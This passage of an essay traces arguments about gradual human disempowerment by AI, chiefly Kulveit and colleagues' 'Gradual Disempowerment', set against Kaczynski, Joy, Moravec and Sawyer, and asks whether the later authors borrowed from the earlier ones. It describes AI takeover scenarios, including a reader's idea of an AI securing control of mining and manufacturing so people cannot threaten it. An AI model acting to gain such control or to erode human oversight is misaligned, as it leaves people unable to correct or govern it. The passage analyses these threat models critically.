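People have also made similar arguments without quoting Kaczynski. When Sawyer reposted his old op-ed in *Bill Joy, 15 years on* (2015), a reader objected that an artificial intelligence would have no need to fight anyone, because by the time it arrived it would already control most mining and manufacturing, so people couldn't threaten it. The reader credited the idea to William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer*. Sawyer replied that machines might find people irrelevant but that nothing showed they must, and that he still considered conscious AI a possible threat to humanity's existence.

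Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues give the fullest recent version of this argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that humanity could permanently lose control of its future through small improvements in AI, without a sudden leap in ability or machines plotting to seize power. Companies that insist on human oversight would lose to companies that don't, and countries would face the same pressure. Decisions would become too fast and complex for people to follow. People might end up like "cattle in an industrial farm", fed by systems they neither understand nor influence.

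Kulveit and colleagues add an account of why institutions serve people. They attribute this partly to voting and shopping, but more to the fact that economies, states and cultures have always needed people to work, pay taxes, fight and pass on ideas. A government that mistreats its people too badly loses its workers and soldiers. When machines can do those jobs, people lose that protection, even if every machine does exactly what its owner asks. Kaczynski made part of this argument in the manifesto, where he wrote that the system feeds people because it couldn't function if they starved. Kulveit and colleagues develop it for all three kinds of institution and argue that trouble in one spreads to the others, as when companies that no longer need workers use their profits to influence the law.

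Kulveit and colleagues also object to remedies like Moravec's tax-funded pensions, because they would make people depend on the state just when it no longer depended on them. Moravec had cited the contented citizens of the Gulf oil states, but Kulveit and colleagues treat oil states as a warning, since governments that live on oil money instead of taxes have less reason to listen to their citizens. Norway is a partial counterexample. It has stayed democratic despite its oil wealth, but it was already a democracy when it found oil. This suggests that institutions can outlast the need that produced them, at least for some decades.

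Their remedies are nothing like Kaczynski's. They propose measuring how much influence people have lost, requiring human oversight of critical decisions, taxing AI revenue, speeding up democratic processes and coordinating internationally. They expect limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps, and they admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. This admission shows only that the problem is unsolved. Kaczynski would have taken it as proof that only a collapse would work, but a collapse would also need a plan.

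Their references don't include Kaczynski, Joy, Kurzweil or Moravec. They credit other predecessors, including the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, who considered whether machines could make necessities unaffordable, and the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who described a "slow-rolling catastrophe" in 2019. The earliest discussion of existential risk they quote is a 2002 paper by Nick Bostrom, which includes a scenario where evolutionary development slowly erodes human potential or values.

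Some of these authors may well have read Joy's essay, which was famous, but a resemblance doesn't show that they took anything from it. Kulveit and colleagues write several times of "drift", as Kaczynski does, but they mean that institutions drift away from what people want, and he means that the human race drifts into dependence. Anyone who thinks about competition and automation for long enough could arrive at either idea. A citation would be evidence of borrowing, and so would one of the copying errors that Kurzweil and Joy passed on.

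*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, describes them as a new class that has emerged "recently" and contrasts them with the sudden takeovers in earlier writing on AI risk. The academic work on them is recent, but Kaczynski had already ruled out both a voluntary handover and a seizure of power by the machines in 1995, and Joy quoted that paragraph in Wired five years later.
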